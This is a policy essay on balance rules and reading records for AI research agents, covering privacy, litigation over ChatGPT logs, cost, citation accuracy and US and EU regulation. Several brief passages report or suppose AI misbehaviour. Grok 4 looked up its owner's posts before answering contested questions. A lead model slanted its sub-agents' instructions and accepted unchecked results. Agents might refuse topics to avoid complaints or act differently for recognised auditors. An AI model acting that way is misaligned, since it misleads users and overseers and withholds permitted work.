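OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* says that finished reports include a "sources used" section and an activity history. It doesn't say whether that section covers pages the agent read but didn't cite, although OpenAI does give developers a list of every address the model consulted. The history can also show how the agent handles its sources. TechFinitive's *ChatGPT Deep Research just got a lot more useful for businesses* describes a test request about people aged 35 to 50. The history showed that sources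 used different age bands and that the agent would take the closest ones. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* doesn't mention uncited pages. It says users can find past reports only if the setting that keeps their activity is turned on.

Peec's *Read vs cited in deep research* reports that in session logs from June 2026, ChatGPT's agent read far more pages than it cited and used forum posts as background. Peec sells a service to companies that want AI tools to mention them, and its summary gives no figures. If Peec is right, the agent's citations leave out some of the least reliable pages it reads.

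Better figures exist for ordinary AI search tools, though they are old. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 13,929 answers from the spring of 2025.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Perplexity's Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |

GPT-4o may have been the least open here, even though it looks the most open. About 7% of its citations were to pages missing from its log, and Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI removed most uncited pages from the log before releasing it. A company could satisfy a loosely worded rule with a log like that. The researchers recommend a standard trace that gives each document a fixed identifier and follows it from the query to the citation. They say the software for this already exists.

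### Does the record show what changed the answer?

Even a perfect record wouldn't prove that the gun-rights briefings swayed agent B. The model may already have favored gun rights, or the briefings may have had no effect. Asking the agent wouldn't settle this, because, as Brueckner and colleagues point out, a model's account of its own reasoning is unreliable.

An inspector could learn more from an experiment: give the model the recorded context many times, then repeat the runs with the briefings replaced by neutral text of equal length. If the two sets of reports differed consistently, the briefings affected what the model wrote. This test would miss earlier effects, such as a briefing that changed how the agent worded its next search.

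Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, avoid the problem by calculating the stance outside the model. They built their system for simulated debates. It extracts the arguments from each message, labels them for or against a proposition, and scores their strength from 0 to 1. When two arguments on the same side are very similar, it counts only the stronger. It then calculates

*L* = Σ *pᵢ* ln(1 + *sᵢγᵢ*)

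*S* = 2 / (1 + *e*⁻ᴸ) − 1

where *pᵢ* is +1 for an argument in favor and −1 for one against, and *sᵢ* is its strength. The weight *γᵢ* takes one value for arguments the agent starts with ("anchoring") and another for arguments it meets later ("uptake"). The stance *S* runs from −1 to +1, and the system tells the model to write its next reply accordingly.

Suppose an agent starts with one argument for permit laws, with a strength of 0.8 and anchoring of 0.5. Its stance is +0.17. It then reads an opposing argument with a strength of 0.9, and uptake is 1. Its stance falls to −0.15, and the record shows which argument caused the change.

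The controls work as intended. Raising uptake from 0.2 to 1.0 moved GPT-4o-mini's final stance on compulsory voting from +0.81 to −0.49. A separate model's ratings of the written replies had a 0.96 correlation with the assigned stances.

But the changes are traceable only because a formula has replaced the model's judgment. The researchers acknowledge that the record shows how their engine updates a stance, and that an unconstrained model might update differently. The formula is also crude. With uptake at 1, three different arguments of strength 0.3 outweigh one of strength 1, so a research agent using it would tend to favor the side with more arguments. The strength scores are another weakness, because people disagree about what makes a good political argument.

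The researchers also applied the formula to online discussions among 2,495 people who gave their opinions before and after. Of these people, 1,379 didn't change their opinion, 542 moved toward the arguments they had received, and 400 moved the opposite way. An observer who tried to predict how those 400 would shift from what they had read would have been wrong. Models may be more predictable than people, but a model's reading list alone is not enough to infer its stance.

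### What does the record reveal about the user?

Someone who asks an agent about abortion law, a union drive or leaving a religion discloses something personal. The record would contain the question in the user's own words and dozens of pages on the subject, so it would reveal much more than a list of library loans.

Removing the question wouldn't solve this. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) tested what an internet provider could infer from the network addresses an agent contacts and the timing of its visits. A reading record would contain far more than that. Agents visit 70 to 140 domains, which leaves a distinctive pattern. From this pattern, the researchers recovered over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in users' prompts. Over several sessions, they inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits. Some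 of the queries came from invented personas, so the figures may differ for real users.

The record could also give a false impression of the user. An agent opens pages its user has never heard of, and a balance rule would make it open some that the user finds repugnant. A historian who studies extremist groups would have much the same record as a recruit.

The legal scholar Neil Richards argues that people need intellectual privacy, the ability to read and think unobserved, because readers who know that someone is watching tend to stick to safe, conventional ideas. On this view, a record can do harm even if it never leaks, because a user who expects the agent to keep one may decide not to ask, especially about contested topics.

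Librarians have long treated reading records as private. The American Library Association's code of ethics commits them to keeping what people look for and borrow confidential, and many libraries delete the link between a borrower and a book once the book is returned. Courts have sometimes protected readers too. In 2002 the Colorado Supreme Court stopped police from searching a Denver bookstore's records to learn whether a suspect had bought books about making drugs.

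### How private are ChatGPT's logs?

Chat logs have had less protection. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* explains that in May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise delete, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), this included chats that users had deleted, which the company normally erases within 30 days. The order covered free and most paid accounts, but not business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose data OpenAI never stored.

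OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep most of the logs it had already set aside. It also had to keep preserving logs for accounts associated with websites the publishers had named, including the social network Parler.

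The publishers also asked for 120 million chat logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, with identifying details removed. OpenAI then proposed to search this sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. OpenAI objected in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) that the full sample would expose people with no connection to the case.

A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the court considered three safeguards sufficient: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and an existing order restricting use of the evidence. The law firm Pearl Cohen adds that Stein thought users had a weaker privacy interest in chats they "voluntarily disclosed to OpenAI" than people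 have in secretly recorded phone calls. In March, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs.

OpenAI says deep-research conversations follow the same data policies as other chats, so a court could presumably demand a reading record in the same way.

Privacy can also be a convenient argument for a company that doesn't want outsiders to see its logs. *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the publishers accused OpenAI of hiding evidence and asked the court to punish it. OpenAI called the allegations false and said it was defending its users' privacy. Any rule on reading records would probably lead to similar disputes.

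### Can a record protect the user?

One answer is to store the record on the user's own computer. K-Dense BYOK keeps each project in an ordinary folder there, and its maker hosts nothing. But if the user chooses a hosted model, everything the model reads still goes to that model's provider. An internet provider could also see the agent's visits, and a court could order the user to hand over the folder. Users could also edit the record before showing it to anyone. The application could send a fingerprint of each finished record to a third party, which would make later changes detectable without revealing its contents.

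Deleting records quickly limits the damage from a leak, but the preservation order overrode OpenAI's 30-day schedule for months. Also, once a record is gone, nobody can check how the agent wrote a policy brief that may influence decisions for years.

A company could instead keep only a summary, such as the share of words that came from each side and from the largest source. For agent B, this would reveal both breaches but little about the user. But an inspector would have to trust the company's labels and its count. OpenAI offered the publishers a summary of how people had used ChatGPT in the sample, and they rejected it. Data Privacy and Security Insider points out that when one side controls the search tools, the other may be unable to check that the results are complete.

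Giving access only to auditors would allow a proper check, and the court's three safeguards are a possible model. Users may still object to strangers reading their questions. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI let outside companies review conversations without users' consent.

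Auditors could avoid most of these problems by asking the questions themselves. They might send an agent 500 requests on contested topics, worded from different political positions, and demand the full record for those requests alone, which would not expose any real user's reading. The main risk is that a company could recognize the auditors' accounts and make the agent search more carefully for them, so the accounts would need to look like ordinary users' accounts. The auditors would learn only how the agent usually reads, and anyone checking a particular report would still need the record from the person who commissioned it.

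## What do the rules cost, and would anything cheaper do as much?

At current prices, requiring an agent to read a second 80,000-word book adds a few dollars to the cost of a report. A more serious risk is that agents cite their sources less accurately when they search more. There are cheaper remedies, such as giving the agent notes instead of books, but researchers have hardly tested them on political material.

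### The price of a second book

Suppose a user asks an agent to study a partisan book of 80,000 words, and a balance rule makes it read an opposing book of the same length. AI companies charge by the token. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a token is roughly 0.75 English words, so the second book adds

80,000 / 0.75 ≈ 107,000 tokens.

Anthropic also warns that its newer models may split the same text into up to 35% more tokens, which would raise the figure to as much as 144,000.

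Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $8 per million input tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. At that price, reading the book once costs about 85 cents. But an agent works in steps, and the model processes its whole context again at each step. Both companies let developers cache text, or store it in processed form. Caching costs about $10 per million tokens, and each later use costs 20 cents per million for Fable and 40 cents for Astra. The table assumes 107,000 tokens and 50 further steps.

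| Extra cost of the opposing book | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Read once | $0.85 | $0.85 |
| Read, cached and kept for 50 more steps | $2.13 | $3.20 |
| Kept for 50 more steps without caching | $43.52 | $43.52 |

Most reports don't need a second book. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens, so 20 extra pages would cost 40 cents to read once. Both companies also charge a cent per search. If the opposing book is under copyright, buying it could easily cost more than having the model read it.

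The delay should also be short. At an assumed 5,000 tokens a second, the model would read the book in about 21 seconds, and finding a suitable book would probably take longer.

Both books also fit in the context window of a current model. Anthropic's recent models accept a million tokens at the standard price. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the guide to the model that preceded GPT-6.2 Astra, gives a limit of 922,000 input tokens, but the input price doubles for any request above 272,000. If GPT-6.2 Astra has the same threshold, the two books would leave room for only about 23 average web pages before the price doubled.

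A reading record costs even less. The text of both books takes up less than a megabyte, and OpenAI charges 10 cents per gigabyte per day for searchable storage, so storing them would cost about 3 cents a year. The main drawback of a record is its effect on users' privacy. Checking compliance could also be expensive if people have to do it. Two inspectors reading both books in full, at 240 words a minute, would each need about 11 hours.

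### More searching, less accurate citations

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately research agents cite their sources. The researchers, at the accounting firm PwC, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Their software extracted each cited claim, opened the page behind it and checked whether the link worked. Another model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

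For the 11 commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of cited pages were relevant. But the pages supported only some of the claims, from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The three open models scored 24% to 51%, and most of their attempts produced no properly cited report.

A claim counted as unsupported if the cited page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left it uncertain, so an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. The software also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so an agent's own reasoning could count as unsupported.

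The researchers then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, for two of the models. The table shows the percentage of claims that the cited pages supported.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

Onweller and colleagues describe this as an average drop of about 42%, but it is 42 percentage points, the average of 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6. The links worked and the pages were relevant at least 92% of the time throughout, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would not notice the decline. Some of the figures may come from small samples. GPT-5.4's 78.6%, for instance, matches 11 supported claims out of 14, so the steep early drop is less certain than the overall trend.

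Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up their sources when they have too many passages to combine. Alternatively, an agent with more searches may write a longer report with more specific claims, which are harder to support. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also didn't test the effect of reading a second side, or of reading more words with the same number of searches. An opposing book might take only a few calls to find and open.

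The result suggests that a rule could make agents do worse if they can meet it by searching more. A source cap is the clearest case. In the earlier example, an agent under a 30% cap had to read 178 more articles before it could read a whole book. If each article took one call, that would exceed the 150 calls at which GPT-5.4 did worst. A balance rule doesn't have to add any reading. The stance quota that Yang, Dong and colleagues tested only changed which five documents the model read, and they detected no loss of accuracy.

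### Would excerpts or neutral notes be enough?

A cheaper model could read the opposing book and write 2,000 words of notes for the main model. With GPT-6.2 Sol as the reader and Astra as the main model, this would cost about 32 cents over the same 50 steps, a tenth of what it costs to give Astra the book. The notes would take up a fortieth of the space the book does.

The closest thing to a direct test of excerpts on political topics gave mixed results. When Geng and colleagues cut each text to the ten sentences most relevant to the topic, Grok 4 still changed most of its answers, even after progressive excerpts (63%), while DeepSeek V3.1 changed only 10%. The excerpts kept the original wording, so the experiment tested the effect of shorter texts rather than neutral ones. The smaller shifts after web research are also inconclusive, since the agents may have found fairer sources.

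No published experiment seems to have replaced a partisan book with neutral notes and measured the difference. The nearest evidence is *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), which tested seven models on high-stakes decisions. Describing the same odds as a chance of loss instead of a chance of gain changed the type of advice in 34.2% of cases. When the prompt gave both figures, this fell to 6.7%, about the same as when the models answered an identical question twice (7.1%). A prompt designed to make the models resist framing reduced it only to 22.8%.

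Changing the material therefore worked better than changing the instructions, as it did with the stance quota. Unlike a probability, though, Kirk's case against rapid reform has no exact neutral form, so somebody has to decide which parts of it are argument and which are spin.

The model that writes the notes may get this wrong. According to *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), older models changed the framing of the original in about 15% to 35% of their summaries of news interviews and product reviews. The most common change in the review summaries, from positive to neutral, would be welcome in neutral notes. But 7% to 9% of the interview summaries turned neutral material negative.

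One remedy for slanted notes has been tested on political text. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a biased prompt had slanted a political summary, prompting the model to reason step by step brought the summary back close to neutral. This could help when a coordinating agent gives its readers one-sided instructions. It wouldn't remove a slant in the source, because a faithful summary of a partisan book is still partisan. Asking for neutrality can also remove information, as it did in Lai and colleagues' tests, where the answers lost neutral facts.

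### Separate readers for each side

For a report on gun control, one agent could read only gun-rights material and another only gun-control material, while a third wrote the report from their notes. The third agent would then judge the issue without one side's book in its context.

*NewsLens* (2026) describes a news-analysis system with a similar design. A progressive analyst and a conservative analyst receive the same article, but neither sees the other's work, because an analyst who saw the other's interpretation first might anchor on it. This is a reason to expect separation to help with partisan books, but nobody appears to have compared separate and shared contexts on long political texts.

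Merging the results will probably be the hardest part. In a nonpolitical test in *MExAS* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 divided 290,956 documents into 179 batches and had smaller models check every document. The share of relevant documents it found rose from 17.7% to 79.7%. But Opus accepted all 5,161 documents that the smaller models had marked "uncertain" after inspecting 30 of them, and only 54.9% of its final selection was correct.

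The lead agent can also bias its readers. In another of these tests, Opus told the smaller models to expect errors in about half of a set of clinical notes, although only 3.8% contained one. Even after two rounds of review, about half of the notes the models flagged had no error. An agent that told its readers to expect weak evidence from gun-rights groups might get back a similarly distorted account. The agent that writes the report may also be biased, and balanced reading notes might not correct that.

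### Starting again in a fresh context

*AMEL* recommends a fresh context (a new session with nothing carried over from earlier ones) for each high-stakes judgment. In its experiments, 12 models reviewed code, moderated comments and rated meals, either in a new session or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers.

| Earlier answers | Average change in the next answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|
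| 90% "no" | 11 |
| 90% "yes" | 5 |
| Half "yes", half "no" | 10 |

An even mix therefore changed the answers almost as much as a run of rejections did. The paper describes this as a drift toward "no", but its formula and a separate test on two models suggest a drift toward "yes", so the size of the change is more reliable than its direction.

This is a reason to doubt that equal amounts of opposing material cancel out. But *AMEL* tested judging tasks with a series of earlier verdicts in the model's context, not political reading with books. The type of material also mattered. In code review, evenly mixed verdicts shifted GPT-4.1 Nano by 30 points and Llama 3.2 3B by 45. On plain factual questions, such as the capital of France, the shifts were only 5 and 18 points, and the 5-point shift could be chance. The effect was also more than twice as large on items where a model was already uncertain,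 and models may be uncertain about many contested questions.

A research agent that writes its report in a fresh context has to bring notes on what it read, and any slant in the notes comes with them. Fresh contexts are more useful between tasks. If a user has an agent study Kirk and then asks about the minimum wage, a new session removes Kirk's influence, as long as the product doesn't carry over memories from the earlier one. The new session also saves money, since keeping an 80,000-word book in the context adds 2 to 4 cents to every step even with caching. *AMEL* notes that fresh contexts cost more for people who grade thousands of items, because they lose the savings from caching, but this matters much less to someone starting a new report.

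### Asking before and after

A developer can check whether reading shifts a model's stance by asking the model the same question before and after it reads. Geng and colleagues used this method with political texts. No one has tested whether acting on the result would improve an agent's reports.

One answer each time isn't enough. Suppose a model supports permit laws about half the time. If it answers *n* times before reading and *n* times afterward, the 95% margin of error on the change is about

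1.96 × √(0.5 / *n*),

or 44 percentage points for 10 answers and 14 points for 100. With the book already cached, having the model answer one question 100 times would cost about $2.13 on Fable and $4.27 on Astra, plus the price of the answers themselves. Ten questions would cost ten times as much, far more than reading an opposing book. That is too expensive for every report, but affordable for a developer who wants to test a new model on a sample of books.

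The model should answer each time in a separate copy of the session, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. The wording and any details about the user have to stay the same, because *Framing the Narrative* warns that models may adapt their political answers to both.

A developer also can't tell from the check whether a shift was justified. An agent that discarded everything that changed its answer would lose sound studies along with propaganda. It would make more sense for the agent to look for opposing material when its answer shifts. That would limit the extra reading to cases where the first book changed the answer, but it would miss cases where the answer stayed the same because the agent already agreed with the book.

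## Who could require such rules, and what do existing ones ask?

None of the main rules in force in late 2026 requires a research agent to balance or limit its reading. Most concern what a model says.

| Rule | What a model reads | What it says | What it logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal purchasing rules | No | Yes | No, though agencies may ask for a feature that cites sources |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | No | No | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 |
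| EU Digital Services Act | Perhaps, as a risk to assess | Perhaps, as a risk to assess | No set log, but researchers can request data |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's neutrality policies | No | Yes | No |

### What the US government asks of the models it buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The only example of an ideological dogma that the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion, whose supporters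 are mostly on the left.

The word "intentionally" matters for research agents. If an agent's report on gun laws is slanted because its search results were slanted, the developer hasn't intentionally built in the slant.

The White House budget office carried out the order through a memo to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. Agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the model or system works, user guides, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. They may also ask for bias test results or a feature that makes the model cite its sources. That feature is the closest thing in the memo to a reading record. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends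 it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has since written a softer contract clause. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause drops earlier language against partisan or ideological judgments and requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritize accuracy and objectivity. Contractors also have seven days to tell the government about any material change that materially increases bias in the outputs, which could include a change to an agent's search system. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and covers agentic systems, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

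The government may also test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. Such testing could conflict with a balance rule. Suppose an official asks how many homicides a permit law prevents, and the agent adds that many gun owners consider permits a violation of their rights. Reviewers might disagree about whether the addition is balance or unsolicited ideology, and the clause lets the government decide.

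### The EU's logging duty

The AI Act requires logs only from systems it classes as high-risk. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. It does not mention search queries or the pages a system opened.

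An agent that writes a policy brief on gun control would normally fall outside this duty. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists as examples of high-risk systems a tool that matches voters to parties and a campaign chatbot that promotes a candidate, but not a chatbot that gives neutral voting information for election authorities. A system that analyzes the facts of a case and selects precedents for a judge is also high-risk, so the same research agent might need to keep logs when it is used by a court but not when it is used by a think tank.

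General-purpose chatbots are a harder case. *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis of the Commission's draft guidelines by the democracy group EPD, concludes that a chatbot could count as a voter-advice tool if it has no safeguards against answering election questions. EPD asks the Commission to say this explicitly in the final guidelines, due by the end of 2026.

Even a compliant log may be of little use for checking balance. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* explains that current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls and errors, and argues that this isn't enough to show how people delegated work and oversaw it. Similarly, a log of tool calls could list every search an agent made but contain none of the text it read.

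### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act comes closer to regulating what an agent reads. ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" under the act on August 31, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By January 2027, OpenAI must begin to assess and reduce the service's "systemic risks". These include harm to civic discourse, elections and "the freedom and pluralism of the media", as the act is reproduced in FRA's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022).

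*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that OpenAI's assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. Independent auditors will check OpenAI's compliance, and vetted researchers can request data. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using such access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

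It isn't settled how much of ChatGPT this covers. The designation is based on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might count as a "related system". Deep research would be hard to exclude, since it searches the web more than anything else in the product.

But the act doesn't define a fair mix of sources. OpenAI will make the first assessment of its own risks, and other companies' record is discouraging. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* reviewed the reports that large platforms published in November 2025 on civic discourse and elections, and found no substantive progress since the first round.

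### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public guide to how its models should behave, sets a standard close to due weight. A model should describe significant views fairly, especially those with support from reliable sources, and should not imply that views are equally well supported when they aren't.

In October 2025 OpenAI published an evaluation of political bias. It used about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, offering a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs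 of political bias, though most of those answers had nothing to do with politics.

The evaluation left out web search because retrieval and source selection involve separate systems. This is a reasonable way to isolate the model, but the results don't show how a research agent would perform.

Anthropic published a different test in November 2025. It has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair sets the same task from opposite political positions, such as writing an essay for a policy and one against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally detailed, engaged and well argued, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the tested model refused.

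| Model | Even-handed pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 |
| Grok 4 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 89 |
| Llama 4 | 66 |

A model can pass this test with two equally one-sided answers. Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views only 28% of the time. One-sided answers are fine when a user asks for persuasive essays, but the audit of finished products by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues would count both essays as one-sided.

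Anthropic's test used a single short prompt for each answer. Neither company tested answers written after long reading, which could give very different results. Grok 4 scored a high 96% on Anthropic's test, but it changed more of its answers after reading than any other model Geng and colleagues tested. Anthropic published its test, so outsiders could repeat it with 80,000 words of Kirk or Rawls already in the model's context.

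No maker of a research agent seems to have published a rule on how balanced the agent's sources must be or what share of them may come from one publisher.

### The fairness doctrine

The closest precedent for compulsory balance is the American fairness doctrine, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) applied to radio and television from 1949 to 1987. Broadcasters had to spend a reasonable amount of time on controversial issues of public importance and give a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views. They could choose the speakers and the format, and they didn't have to give each side equal time or balance every program. The doctrine was therefore looser than a 50:50 quota, and it applied only to what stations broadcast, not to what reporters read.

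Critics said the fairness doctrine discouraged the coverage it was supposed to improve. A station that broadcast something controversial risked complaints, legal fees and having to give free airtime for replies, which it could mostly avoid by playing music instead. The FCC accepted this argument in 1985, but it relied heavily on accounts from broadcasters, who wanted the doctrine abolished.

The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa later found that the share of AM stations with news, talk or similar formats rose from about 7% in 1987 to 28% in 1995. This fits the idea that the doctrine had discouraged such programs. But AM stations were also losing their music audience to FM, and satellites had made national talk shows cheap to distribute, so some of the growth would probably have happened anyway. The figures also don't show how many views the programs included.

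Defenders of the fairness doctrine argued that the few companies licensed to use scarce public frequencies owed listeners something in return. The Supreme Court accepted this argument and upheld the doctrine in 1969. The doctrine sometimes put views on the air that stations would have left out. From 1967 the FCC required stations that ran cigarette advertisements to broadcast anti-smoking messages too. In Jackson, Mississippi, civil-rights campaigners invoked the doctrine against a television station that had kept supporters of integration off the air, and the station eventually lost its license.

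Politicians also abused the Fairness Doctrine. Bill Ruder, a Kennedy administration official, later described a strategy of using it "to challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until controversial programs became too expensive. The FCC didn't have to punish anyone for this to work, because answering complaints cost money.

A balance rule for agents could have a similar effect. A company that feared complaints about reports on gun control could make its agent refuse the topic or write something so vague that nobody would object. Both companies' evaluations count refusals, so regulators could at least detect those. The scarcity argument is weaker for AI because anyone can switch to another agent, although only a few companies make the best models.

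### The objection to official viewpoints

A government that requires balance has to decide, or appoint someone to decide, which views count as sides and how much space each deserves. American courts tend to reject such requirements outside broadcasting. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticized. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance.

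Courts haven't decided whether these precedents protect an AI company's outputs, or how much it matters that a company chooses how to train its model but doesn't choose each sentence. Users have an interest too. Someone who wants an agent to read only gun-rights authors has a good claim to be left alone, as they would in a library.

A rule requiring reading records doesn't prescribe any view, so it should be easier to defend, but it could still be challenged. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and extremism.

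The same objection arises in Europe. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work*, a law article, argues that the Commission should not define the substantive standards for systemic risks, because guarantees of free expression bind it directly. The article proposes that the Commission run the procedure while civil-society groups develop the standards. Somebody would still have to choose those groups. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* describes an official report that repeatedly denies that the act threatens free speech and notes that companies can also restrict debate by removing too much content.

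### Law, purchasing, company policy or user settings

| Route | Whom it reaches | Who judges compliance | How those in power could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Everyone who uses a covered product | A regulator, then the courts | Investigate companies whose agents write unwelcome reports |
| Public purchasing | Government users, and others if the company changes its product for everyone | Contracting officials | Threaten to cancel contracts |
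| Company policy | All of a company's users | The company, unless it admits auditors | Favor the owner's views and call them neutral |
| User settings | People who turn them on | The user | An employer or school could lock a one-sided setting |

Only law can bind every company, including unwilling ones. It is also the slowest kind of rule to correct, so a badly drawn list of sides could stay in force for years. Independent courts limit abuse, but the fairness doctrine showed that a complaint can do damage long before a court hears it.

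Purchasing rules avoid some of the free-speech problem because a government can choose what it buys for its own staff. The danger is that a company has so much to lose. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute with the Pentagon over how it could use the company's model. That dispute wasn't about balance, but companies that saw it will be wary of failing a test for ideological content. A later administration could also keep the GSA clause word for word and test for a different ideology.

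Company policy is faster, and the company has access to the logs it would need to check an agent's reading. But its owners also have views on contested topics. In July 2025, users noticed from the searches Grok 4 displayed that it sometimes looked for Elon Musk's posts before answering questions on such topics. Musk controls xAI, which makes Grok. xAI said the model had inferred that it should find out what the company or Musk thought. The company changed the model's instructions.

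User settings raise the fewest objections of principle. A user could ask for opposing sources on one report, turn them off for another and keep the reading record on their own computer. But the people who most need opposing sources may be the least likely to ask for them, so the default setting matters a lot. If a company turned balance on by default, most people would probably leave it on, and a historian who wanted only one movement's writings could turn it off. The company would still have to decide what counts as balanced.
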